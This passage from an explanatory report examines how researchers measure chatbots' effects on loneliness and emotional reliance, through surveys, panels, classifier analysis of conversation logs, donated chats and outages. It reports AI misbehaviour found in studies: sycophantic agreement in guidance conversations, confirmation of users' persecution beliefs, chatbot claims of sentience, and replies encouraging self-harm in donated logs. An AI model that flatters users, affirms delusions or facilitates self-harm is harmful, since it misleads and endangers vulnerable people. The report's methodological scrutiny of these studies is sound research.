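In the example, companion users score 0.41 points lower even though the chatbot has no effect on them. This is close to the 0.48-point gap that Zhang and colleagues found. The gap in the example would disappear if researchers compared lonely users only with lonely non-users.

Controlling for loneliness works only if researchers can tell who is lonely. If their survey question puts 20% of people in the wrong group, companion users would still score 0.34 points lower than non-users among those classed as lonely, and 0.23 points lower among those classed as not lonely. A researcher who used this question to control for loneliness could easily mistake the remaining difference for an effect of the chatbot.

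The result also depends on which characteristics researchers adjust for. In another of Zhang and colleagues' models, which included the size of people's social networks but left out intensity of use, the gap for people who mainly sought companionship was only 0.22 points. Neither model adjusted for people's mental health before they began using the app.

Personality could explain part of the link too. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood), social network size and problematic use predicted loneliness, but usage did not directly predict it.

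Some associations between chatbot use and well-being give researchers reason to doubt their methods. In *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, those who used AI for chat or companionship had slightly more depressive symptoms, but the link was stronger for those who used it for programming or writing. This stronger link is probably due to other differences between students, such as how much work they have, although using AI for these tasks could itself cause symptoms. Other differences could also explain the link with companionship.

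Confounding can also hide harm. Daily AI users in the survey by Perlis and colleagues were richer and better educated than other people, and wealth and education are often associated with better mental health. If the team had not adjusted for these differences, any harmful effect could have looked smaller than it was.

### Following the same people over time

A panel study questions the same people repeatedly, which helps with both reverse causation and confounding. Researchers can see whether loneliness tends to rise before chatbot use or after it. They can also compare each person with themselves, using

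change from usual = this survey's answer − the person's own average

Suppose that Asha talks to a companion chatbot 10 times a month on average and usually rates her loneliness at 6 out of 7, while Ben averages 2 chats and a rating of 3. A single survey would link more chatbot use to more loneliness. But Asha's own ratings could follow the opposite pattern, falling to 5 in months when she chats 12 times and rising to 7 when she chats 8 times. Comparing her with herself removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as her childhood or a lasting tendency to worry, even if nobody has measured it.

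Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults in the UK, US, Canada and Australia for a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people took part and 979 completed all four surveys, which were four months apart. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents said they had used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

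Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that increased use also predicted greater isolation at the next survey. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict less connection.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that social connection is part of a more stable self-image, which chatbots would change more slowly. That may be right, but the evidence of harm came from a single question in an exploratory analysis, so it could also be a chance result. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is stronger, because both measures supported it.

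Results from other panels are mixed. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months. At a single point in time, people who asked ChatGPT questions or sought its advice tended to be lonelier and have lower well-being, but this use did not predict changes over the six months. Using it for programming did predict a fall in well-being.

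Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. They concluded that sustained companionship was linked to lower well-being, mainly because heavier users spent less time with other people. Their results are weaker than this suggests:

- Use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later, once the team accounted for well-being at the start and later use. The link ran through chatbot use at the second survey.
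- The second survey was also the only one to ask about time spent with other people. People who had become unhappy during the year might have withdrawn from friends and turned to chatbots as a result.
- For intensity of use, the link that ran through time with other people was −0.02 standard deviations. The remaining link was −0.06. It was not statistically significant, but it was larger than the part that time with other people was supposed to explain.

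Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, many because they had left Prolific. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and had used the chatbot less intensively. The team adjusted for these differences, but could not adjust for what happened to the missing people during the year, such as finding a partner and deleting both the chatbot app and Prolific.

Even a panel with many surveys and few dropouts can't rule out events that change both loneliness and chatbot use. If Asha loses her job in May, she may feel isolated in June and start using a chatbot more in July. Her loneliness might then deepen because she is still unemployed, but comparing her with her own past would make the chatbot seem responsible. Folk and Dunn reduced this problem by asking about events such as breakups and moving house, though no list can include every relevant event.

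Surveys four months apart could also miss a brief lift in mood and obscure the course of a change that takes only a few weeks. Daily diaries would be better suited to short-term changes, but existing diary studies are small or were designed for other purposes. *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots* asked people to record significant moments during four weeks with two therapy chatbots, mainly to learn how a relationship with the software develops. Trylińska-Tekielska, Fijałkowski and colleagues (2026), in *A pilot study of human–AI conversational interaction*, collected diaries from 19 psychology students who chose whether to talk to a chatbot or a psychologist. Any difference between the groups could therefore reflect existing differences between the students who made each choice.

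Researchers can also compare people's public posts from before and after they start using an AI companion. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026) found that Reddit users afterwards wrote more about grief and about other people, but also more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Someone who downloaded Replika just after a bereavement would show much the same change even if the app had no effect.

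### Evidence that chatbots help

Some studies link chatbots to less loneliness. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, Hu (2026) surveyed 1,200 Chinese students three times, about eight weeks apart. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third, after adjustment for earlier loneliness. But feeling supported by chatbots also predicted more social anxiety, which predicted more loneliness. The link with lower loneliness appeared among students who had strong support from other people but not among those who lacked it.

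This result deserves the same scepticism as the evidence of harm. Hu's model did not fully separate changes within students from lasting differences between them. The study also measured how supported students felt rather than how much they used chatbots. A student who finds most people and things supportive may be less lonely with or without AI.

Among older adults in Guangzhou, using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower loneliness, especially for those with few human connections, according to *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*. This is the reverse of Hu's pattern. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* describes a large Japanese study in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, especially among very lonely people. Chatbots may help people more when they have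 few other sources of companionship. But older people who use chatbots may also be healthier, or have family who visit and help them set one up. The Guangzhou study surveyed people only once, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

Many users are sure that chatbots help them. One Character.AI user wrote, "They actually help me sort out my panic attacks better than humans do." Others described relief from loneliness or a chance to practise social skills. These accounts are good evidence of how people experience the conversations, but weaker evidence that chatbots make them feel better, because people tend to seek comfort when they feel worst. If someone's loneliness is usually 5 out of 10 and they open the app on nights when it reaches 8, they will probably feel better the next day whatever they do.

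The same problem applies to claims that chatbots relieve suicidal thoughts, where much more is at stake. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that chatbots may contribute to suicide prevention. A person who says that a chatbot kept them alive may be right, but can't know what would have happened without it. Surveys also reach only survivors, so they would miss anyone who died after a chatbot made things worse.

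Varadarajan and colleagues found that people with and without suicidal thoughts in the past year reported broadly similar benefits from AI support. Those with suicidal thoughts reported relying on AI more and encountering more AI behaviour that could facilitate harm. This could mean that chatbots respond worse to people at risk, or that these people have more conversations in which a bad reply would be dangerous.

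Users' reports of harm are no easier to verify. Another Character.AI user wrote, "I do not talk to my husband anymore." The chatbot may have replaced their conversations, or she may have started using it because they had already stopped talking.

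## Analysing conversation logs

Conversation logs let researchers count emotional conversations without relying on users' memories, but the logs don't show how people felt afterwards or whom they might have talked to instead of the AI.

### How companies turn chats into percentages

Chatbot companies hold far more conversations than people could read, and many of the conversations are private. Analysts therefore draw a sample, have a language model label each conversation, and publish only totals. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described the tool that Anthropic uses for this:

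1. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details.
2. The software groups similar summaries together.
3. It discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group.
5. A final check removes any group whose description contains private information.

Analysts see the groups without reading the individual conversations. To look for something specific, such as people seeking companionship, they can also have a model answer a fixed question about every conversation and count the answers.

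Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they knew, and it put 94% of them in the right broad category. They also audited 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final groups. They could not formally guarantee privacy, because the usual mathematical guarantees are hard to apply to the free text Clio produces.

The accuracy test gives less reason to trust results about emotional reliance than results about topics, because a model can tell a request for Python code from a request for a recipe more easily than it can tell dependence from habit. The minimum group size would also hide an unusual kind of attachment that only a few accounts show. Money is a smaller obstacle, as analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

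### OpenAI's study with MIT

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed more than 3 million conversations. They studied Advanced Voice Mode, in which people speak to ChatGPT, because they expected speech to encourage emotional use. They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on at least one day.

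The team built 25 classifiers, each a written question for a language model. Five broad ones covered loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. If one of these gave a positive result, the model then answered related questions from the 20 narrower ones, such as whether the user preferred the chatbot to people or whether ChatGPT used a pet name. This saved much computing, but the narrower classifiers could not flag a conversation that the broad ones had missed. Nobody read the chats, and the team kept only the labels.

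A pop-up survey received 4,076 responses. Power users were slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend, though most people in both groups did not. For about 400 people, the researchers could link the answers to conversations labelled by classifiers. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to have more conversations labelled as emotional, which suggests that the classifiers detect something users would recognise. But these 400 people may not have been typical voice users, because they had chosen to answer a pop-up on ChatGPT's website, while the voice mode was at first available only on phones.

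Emotional use was very uneven even among the heaviest users. The team looked at about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English. For most classifiers, the majority of these users triggered the classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations, while a few triggered it in more than half. An average across all users would barely reflect the second group, although its members are the most likely to rely on the chatbot.

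The researchers also followed power users over time. Most showed little change or a decline in emotional conversations, and a small group showed an increase. Since people entered the study on a day of very heavy use, part of the decline could be a return to their normal habits. The logs don't record events in users' lives, so the researchers can't use them to explain the increases either.

In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers were 3 to 10 times as likely to give a positive result for voice chats as for text. A randomised trial that ran alongside the log study did not find clear evidence that speech makes people more emotional. The difference may instead arise because people who want an emotional conversation prefer to talk.

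False positives are also more likely in long conversations. In the trial, the team ran the classifiers on each message and flagged the whole conversation if any message tested positive. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of messages, independently of one another, it would wrongly flag 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, of conversations with 50 messages. Heavy users have longer conversations, so they would look more emotional even if they were not.

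Phang and colleagues checked for this by calculating how likely a random selection of K messages would be to include a flagged one:

adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

where N is the number of messages, m is the number flagged, and C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. With one flag in 50 messages and K set at 10, the conversation scores 0.2 instead of 1. The heaviest users scored somewhat lower after the adjustment, but the overall pattern remained.

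### Signs of attachment and crisis on ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that, in a given week, 0.15% of users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The *International AI Safety Report* cites the 0.07% figure. Some people fall into more than one category, so the percentages can't be added together.

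*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million, and 0.15% of that is about 1.2 million people.

OpenAI defines emotional reliance much as this report does. It distinguishes healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. Its 0.15% figure is therefore a better guide to reliance than AISI's 33%, which counts even occasional use. However, OpenAI called its figures initial estimates that might change materially, and they are now more than a year old.

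The yearly share also can't be calculated from the weekly one alone. In a fixed group of users, a weekly share of 0.15% would mean a yearly share of 0.15% if the same people showed heightened attachment every week, but 7.8% (52 × 0.15%) if no one did so in more than one week. The first pattern would suggest that a small group has a lasting problem, and the second that many people have a brief one.

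### Anthropic's studies of Claude

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found that 2.9% of conversations were "affective", meaning personal exchanges in which someone sought advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or romantic or sexual role-play. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. The sample was about 4.5 million conversations from two weeks in April 2025. The researchers excluded requests to write something, such as a story or business document, and role-play with fewer than four user messages.

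According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), three people labelled 100 conversations by hand to check Claude's classifications. They agreed with Claude on the type of conversation 84.3% of the time. The conversations came from users who had chosen to share them, for example when reporting a bug, so they may have been easier or harder to classify than ordinary ones.

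Users' language became slightly more positive over the course of these conversations. Anthropic found this somewhat reassuring but did not claim a lasting benefit, noting that people may simply describe their problem first and then discuss it more calmly. It did not follow users over time or analyse them individually, which made dependence difficult to study.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) began with 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and reduced them to about 639,000 so that each came from a different user. In about 6% of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health, careers, relationships and money accounted for 76% of these questions. Some of this guidance is emotional support, but a person who asks whether to refinance a mortgage may not want comfort.

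Another classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude sometimes agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. In 22% of the guidance conversations, users mentioned other sources of help, such as friends or professionals. Other users may have had such help without mentioning it, so the logs can't show how many people had only Claude to ask.

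Sharma and colleagues looked for more serious effects in 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025. They studied "disempowerment", in which a conversation leads someone to believe false things, adopt values that are not their own, or act against their values. About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In one pattern, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' claims that relatives or government agencies were secretly persecuting them.

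The team also rated attachment, dependence and vulnerability, which it expected to make disempowerment more likely. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. People in the most dependent group consulted Claude about nearly everything, including whether to shower or eat first. The rate of potential disempowerment rose with ratings for attachment or dependence. This does not establish that attachment causes disempowerment, since a person in crisis may be both more attached and more easily misled.

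Most of these ratings concern what could happen. In 0.048% of conversations, however, the classifier found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% it found signs of actions that did not reflect the user's values, such as sending a message Claude drafted and regretting it. Sharma and colleagues regard these rates as probable lower bounds because people may never return to tell Claude what happened. The classifier would miss those cases, but false positives would inflate the rates.

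They also found that moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The evidence came from chats that users submitted as feedback, so the trend could reflect a change in who sends feedback. Users gave the moderate or severe cases more thumbs-up ratings than average, which means a company relying on such ratings to improve its chatbot could make the problem worse.

### Messages, conversations and users

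The companies' figures look as if they disagree with each other and with the surveys, but they count different things.

| Source | What the classifier looked for | Share | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Potentially heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | Users in a week |
| | | 0.03% | Messages |
| | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | Users in a week |
| | Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | Messages |
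| | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | Users in a week |
| | | 0.01% | Messages |
| Anthropic, April 2025 data | Affective conversation | 2.9% | Conversations |
| | Companionship or role-play | Under 0.5% | Conversations |
| Anthropic, March–April 2026 data | Request for personal guidance | About 6% | Conversations, one per user |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% | Conversations |
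| | Severe vulnerability | About 0.3% | Conversations |

A small share of conversations is compatible with a large share of people. Suppose that 100 people each have 300 chatbot conversations a year. Thirty of them have 10 emotional conversations each, 3 have 190 each, and the other 67 have none. (These numbers are invented.) Then:

Emotional conversations: 30 × 10 + 3 × 190 = 870

Share of conversations: 870 / 30,000 = 2.9%

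Share of people in a year: 33 / 100 = 33%

The same behaviour produces both Anthropic's 2.9% and AISI's 33%. If each of the 30 occasional users had emotional conversations in ten different weeks of the year, and the other three had at least one every week, about 9% of the group would have one in a typical week.

AISI's daily figure is harder to reconcile with the logs. In the same example, four people who each had one emotional conversation a day would alone account for 1,460 a year, or 4.9% of the total. AISI's sample may have contained too many heavy users, and Claude's users may be unusually interested in work. The way companies count could also matter, because a person who returns to the same chat every evening may produce one very long conversation in the logs rather than 365 separate ones.

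Counting messages instead of users makes emotional use look rarer still, because even a very attached user asks about other things. If users with heightened attachment sent as many messages as everyone else, OpenAI's figures would mean that about one in five of their messages (0.03 / 0.15) showed attachment. If they sent five times as many, about one in 25 would. OpenAI has since written that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across several messages, in which case a classifier would need the whole exchange to find them.

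Anthropic's guidance study comes closest to counting people, but it included only one conversation per person. Someone who asked for guidance in one chat out of ten would usually appear in the sample as never having asked.

### When classifiers look for rare events

Classifier errors, like false survey answers, distort estimates most when the behaviour is rare. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of real cases it catches, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged.

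Suppose that 0.15% of a million users are emotionally reliant on a chatbot. A classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others, so its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.99:

Real cases flagged: 1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350

Other people flagged: 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985

Observed rate: 11,335 / 1,000,000 ≈ 1.13%

Share of flagged people who are real cases: 1,350 / 11,335 ≈ 12%

The classifier's estimate is more than seven times the true rate, and about 88% of the people it flags are not reliant, even though the classifier sounds accurate. OpenAI makes the same point about its own system, comparing it to a rare-disease test that flags more healthy people than sick ones.

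Researchers who know how often a classifier errs can correct the rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.01134 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.0015, or 0.15%, as it should. But the correction needs an extremely precise estimate of specificity. If researchers get it wrong by half a percentage point, the result is useless:

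| Specificity that researchers assume | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 98.5% | −0.41%, which is impossible |
| 99.0% (the true value) | 0.15% |
| 99.5% | 0.71%, nearly five times too high |

Hand-labelling about 1,500 people who are not reliant would estimate the specificity with a margin of error of half a percentage point. Reducing the margin to 0.05 points would require labelling about 150,000 people, and even then the corrected rate could be wrong by more than a third.

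If 0.15% is the share of users OpenAI's classifier flagged, its specificity must be at least about 99.85%, which is higher than in the example. Wrongly flagging 1% of users would have produced an observed rate of about 1% even with no real cases. The true rate is still very uncertain. With a specificity of 99.9% and a sensitivity of 90%, an observed rate of 0.15% would mean a true rate of about 0.06%. With no false positives and a sensitivity of 50%, the true rate would be 0.30%. OpenAI did not publish the classifier's specificity or sensitivity with its estimates.

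Sharma and colleagues reported that over 95% of their classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's. Since the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), a classifier could rate every moderate case as severe and still pass this test. Their first screening step also kept almost 90% of the conversations with any moderate or severe rating, so the rest never reached the main classifier.

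Reading the flagged cases is a much cheaper way to deal with false positives. If researchers read a random 1,000 of the 11,335 flagged cases in the example, they would find that about 12% were real, give or take two percentage points. They could then use

true rate = observed rate × share of flagged cases that are real / sensitivity

and arrive at about 0.15%, with a range of roughly 0.12% to 0.18% if they knew the sensitivity. Finding out the sensitivity is harder. The classifier missed 150 real cases among nearly 989,000 unflagged people, so a researcher would have to check about 6,600 of those people to find one.

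This method also requires someone to read the most sensitive chats on the platform, which the studies' privacy rules are designed to prevent. OpenAI had no human read the conversations in its study with MIT, and Anthropic checked its classifiers on chats that users had agreed to share. Both choices protect users' privacy but make the rates harder to verify.

### Chats that users donate

Researchers can read conversations more closely when users share them. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many of the participants came from a support group, and some had already told their stories to journalists. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model.

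The team wrote descriptions of 28 behaviours and used a Gemini model to look for them in every message. It found delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages, and claims or hints of sentience in 21.2% of the chatbots' messages. Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in the conversation may have been more likely to express romantic interest.

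The participants had agreed to let researchers read their messages, so two researchers checked every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages (85%) but only 82 of 133 violent ones (62%). Without this check, the study would have overstated the number of violent messages by about 60%. The researchers did not read all the unflagged messages, so they can't say how many the model missed. They recommend caution about any proportion based on a language model's labels, including their own.

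In about 56% of cases, the chatbot responded to suicidal thoughts by discouraging self-harm or pointing to outside help. In about 10%, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. These failures are alarming, but the sample can't show how common they are among users in general. Because the team included only logs that showed signs of delusion, the sample also can't show which behaviours set these conversations apart. All 19 people expressed a bond with the chatbot, but so might many heavy users who never became delusional. Comparing the logs of both groups would help separate warning signs from ordinary features of long chats.

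Donated chats can also improve model tests. *DelusionEval* (2026) used transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals to test newer chatbots, and found that the chatbots still showed behaviours typical of such spirals.

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversation histories from 110 adult users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, after removing histories that consisted only of role-play. Human readers found at least one sign of emotional overreliance in 63.2% of the histories but only 9.8% of users' messages. Five histories contained 61% of the flagged messages, an imbalance similar to the one Phang and colleagues found among ChatGPT's power users.

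The 63.2% figure depends on a broad list of signs. The most common was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, such as when a user asked a character about its life as a spy. Signs closer to emotional reliance were much rarer. Emotional dependence on the AI appeared in 16 histories, not needing to talk to other people in five, and compulsive returning in one. The readers found harm linked to the relationship, such as distress or anger, in 10.5% of the histories.

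Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether language models could find the same signs. The best set-ups did well on 12 of the 14, but one in five messages in the test sets was a real example, a far higher share than in real chats. In such a test set, 90% of the messages flagged by a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97.5% would be real examples. But users' claims that the AI was uniquely able to meet their needs appeared only 16 times in 12,726 messages. At that rate, about 4% of the messages flagged by the same classifier would be real examples. The researchers warn against applying their precision figures to ordinary conversations.

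Donors may also differ from other users. In the survey that supplied Nguyen and colleagues' data, 167 of 303 users agreed to donate, and 37 of those sent only screenshots. Donations are therefore better for learning what happens in a conversation than for estimating how many people have similar conversations.

### Who can check the results

Companies decide which logs to analyse and which results to publish. OpenAI's partnership with MIT did not solve this problem. The MIT researchers advised on the survey and helped run the trial, but OpenAI's staff analysed ChatGPT's logs. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that companies have a competitive reason to keep usage data secret even when publishing it would benefit the public.

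OpenAI and Anthropic have published the wording of many of their classifiers, so outside researchers can run them on public or donated chats and compare the labels with human judgements. Outside researchers can't confirm that the company drew a fair sample, or find out how often the classifier errs on its real traffic. A classifier that works well on public chats may perform differently on a platform where the users are different and the cases it looks for are much rarer.

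Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful events with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories. The records would include borderline cases, which might reveal early warning signs. They also want companies to publish the results of safety experiments, whatever those results show. But long, intimate chats are difficult to anonymise because the details that make them useful to a psychologist can also identify the user.

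European Union law gives researchers two limited ways to obtain conversation logs. Data protection rules entitle people to a copy of their personal data, which they can donate to researchers. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society, but it covers a chatbot only if the European Commission designates the service as one of these.

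Lawsuits may reveal other records. OpenAI reports that a court has combined a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT in a single California proceeding. Courts can order companies to hand over evidence, but the evidence would mostly concern people who say they were harmed, and much of it could remain confidential.

Companies could also let independent researchers run their own classifiers on the logs and take away only the totals. The researchers would choose the sample, and could estimate the false positives by reading flagged chats from users who had agreed to it. The company would not have to release any transcripts.

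## Service outages, withdrawn models and individual cases

Chatbots sometimes break down, and companies sometimes change or withdraw them. Researchers can treat these events as natural experiments, because users don't control who loses access or when. If thousands of people become distressed in the hour that a companion app fails, divorces and lost jobs are unlikely explanations, because few of those people would have experienced either in that same hour.

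Other things can still change at the same time, so researchers need a comparison group:

effect = (after − before, where people lost access) − (after − before, where they did not)

Suppose that 5% of posts on a companion app's forum express anxiety on a normal evening and 9% do so during an outage. Suppose also that the share rises from 5% to 6% over the same period on the forum of an app that kept working. The estimated effect of the outage is 4 − 1 = 3 percentage points.

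Researchers have used ChatGPT outages to study learning. For each question, *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) measured how many seconds of ChatGPT downtime fell between a student's first and last submissions. This downtime changed how much students could use ChatGPT, and it was unrelated to their ability or motivation.

The method can fail if people get around the loss of access. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reports that when Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, users' output fell only briefly because they found ways past the block. The people most attached to a companion would have the strongest reason to do the same. Outages can also overlap. *AIDA* (2026), a registry built for financial research, lists 2,977 incidents at AI and cloud providers between January 2025 and October 2026, and it excludes any comparison period in which another incident occurred.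 Servers may also fail because too many people are online, in which case the timing depends partly on what users are doing.

### The Character.AI outage

AISI studied several days of activity on Reddit's Character.AI forum, which has about 2.5 million members. The forum normally received about 33 posts an hour. During an outage on 10 June 2025, posting rose to more than 30 times that rate. Many posts during outages described what AISI considered symptoms of withdrawal, such as anxiety, depression and restlessness. People also wrote about losing sleep or neglecting their responsibilities, and some asked other users for support.

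The surge is less dramatic as a share of the membership:

33 × 30 ≈ 1,000 posts an hour

1,000 / 2,500,000 = 0.04%

Even if a different person wrote each post, only about one member in 2,500 posted in that hour. That share doesn't measure how many were upset, because most members probably weren't trying to use the app at the time, and many upset people wouldn't post.

A better denominator would be the number of people who tried to open the app. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 3.5 million daily visitors to Character.AI in 2024. If visitors arrived evenly through the day, there would be about 146,000 an hour, and 1,000 posts would equal about 0.7% of an hour's visitors. In some of those posts, however, users would only have been asking whether the site was down.

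The posts about withdrawal are also hard to interpret without knowing how common they are on an ordinary day. If a hypothetical 5% of posts always mentioned lost sleep or neglected work, there would be one or two such posts an hour normally and about 50 an hour during the surge. AISI gives neither a count nor a share for these posts, so extra traffic could account for some of the apparent rise.

AISI also doesn't report a comparison with outages of services that people don't see as companions, such as a banking app or a code-hosting site. People complain when those fail too. A fair test would match outages by length and time of day, remove service names from the posts, and have raters count the posts that express distress. Video games would be an especially demanding comparison, because people can love a game without seeing it as a companion.

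*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to this comparison, although its survey covered imagined losses. In the survey, 120 users of the companion app Replika rated how they would feel if various things ceased to exist. On average, their expected disappointment at losing Replika was 74.9 out of 100, almost the same as for their favourite app (75.4). Their ratings for mourning were 64.0 for Replika, 46.6 for a favourite brand and 74.8 for a pet, and they expected to mourn Replika more than their favourite app. Complaints could therefore surge in much the same way after the loss of a companion app or an ordinary app, even if users grieved only for the companion.

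*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) quotes a teenager who described having a panic attack after waking up to find the chatbot site unavailable, but notes that outages did not necessarily distress every user. The definition of emotional reliance requires this kind of distress at a chatbot's absence. A forum can't show how common it is, but a trial can measure separation distress in every participant, including people who would never post about it.

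### Replika, Soulmate and GPT-4o

Companies may withdraw a feature or model permanently, which gives researchers more time to observe the reaction than an outage does. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning them. Companions that had joined in before now replied, "let's change the subject".

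De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. They used language models to classify each post as positive, negative or neutral and to identify its main emotion. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 a day after it. The forums had become about four times as busy, but the share of negative posts still rose by 11 percentage points on average and stayed high for nearly a month.

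The team made two comparisons:

| Period compared | Change in the share of negative posts | Difference from February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of erotic role-play, February 2023 | +11 points | |
| Same dates in 2022 | −1 point | 12 points |
| Another Replika update, June 2023 | −4 points | 15 points |

These comparisons make it unlikely that the time of year, or users' dislike of updates in general, explains the reaction. They don't show that users were mainly grieving. Sadness was the most common negative emotion after the change, but it was not significantly more common than anger or fear. Erotic role-play was a paid feature, so some customers may have been angry at losing something they had bought. The people who posted afterwards may also have differed from those who posted before.

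Do and colleagues describe a study by Jaime Banks of grief over the shutdown of another companion app, Soulmate. Banks collected written accounts from 58 users around the time of the closure. The company had announced the shutdown about a week in advance, which gave users some time to say goodbye. Most found the loss emotionally complex. They often described it as a death and tried to recreate their companion on another platform. The study had no comparison group and included only people willing to write about their loss, so it cannot show how common these reactions were among Soulmate users.

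General-purpose chatbots can provoke similar reactions. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model, then temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users in response to protests. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes users who thought of GPT-4o as a unique individual. One had used ChatGPT to reach a companion called Rui, who the user believed could not exist on another model, and another wished for "a chance to say goodbye".

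The campaign to keep GPT-4o was about more than companionship. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts from the campaign. About 15% concerned users' experiences with the model, including creative work and practical help as well as companionship and loss. Another 11% concerned the campaign itself, and 10% concerned users' rights and the governance of AI. Comments collected for *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) were similarly mixed. One Japanese user had "cried all morning", while an English-speaking user complained that the new model contradicted itself.

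Many users called the newer models cold or robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the models directly and did not find that empathy was what had changed. Users may still have missed a familiar style, or been upset because they knew the model was gone. Their grief is evidence that they were attached to GPT-4o, but not that its replacement offered worse support.

*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn et al., 2025) analysed the top posts in a Reddit community for people with AI partners, using close reading and automated classifiers. Members often described relationships that had grown out of using a chatbot for something else. They reported constant support and less loneliness, but also emotional dependency and grief when updates changed their partners. The top posts are those that other members liked, so the sample was more likely to include accounts of happy relationships or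 painful losses than accounts of losing interest.

### Comparing many disruptions

Do and colleagues collected 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or ended access to an AI companion. They had enough data to analyse 19 of them, using about 7.1 million posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. Classifiers looked for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, and a word list measured the emotional tone of language associated with grief. In simplified form, the team modelled each day as

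level = baseline + existing trend + changes on other forums + jump after the disruption + change in trend

The other forums were for films, mental health and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Including them helped separate the effect of a disruption from wider changes in what people were posting. But Alexa's users hadn't lost Alexa, so this comparison can't show how people react to losing other products they like.

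For a disruption of average risk, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 12%. If 2.0% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before the disruption, about 2.2% would afterwards. The 12% estimate was uncertain, as its 95% interval included no change. The odds that a post expressed stress rose by about 6%, then declined over the following days.

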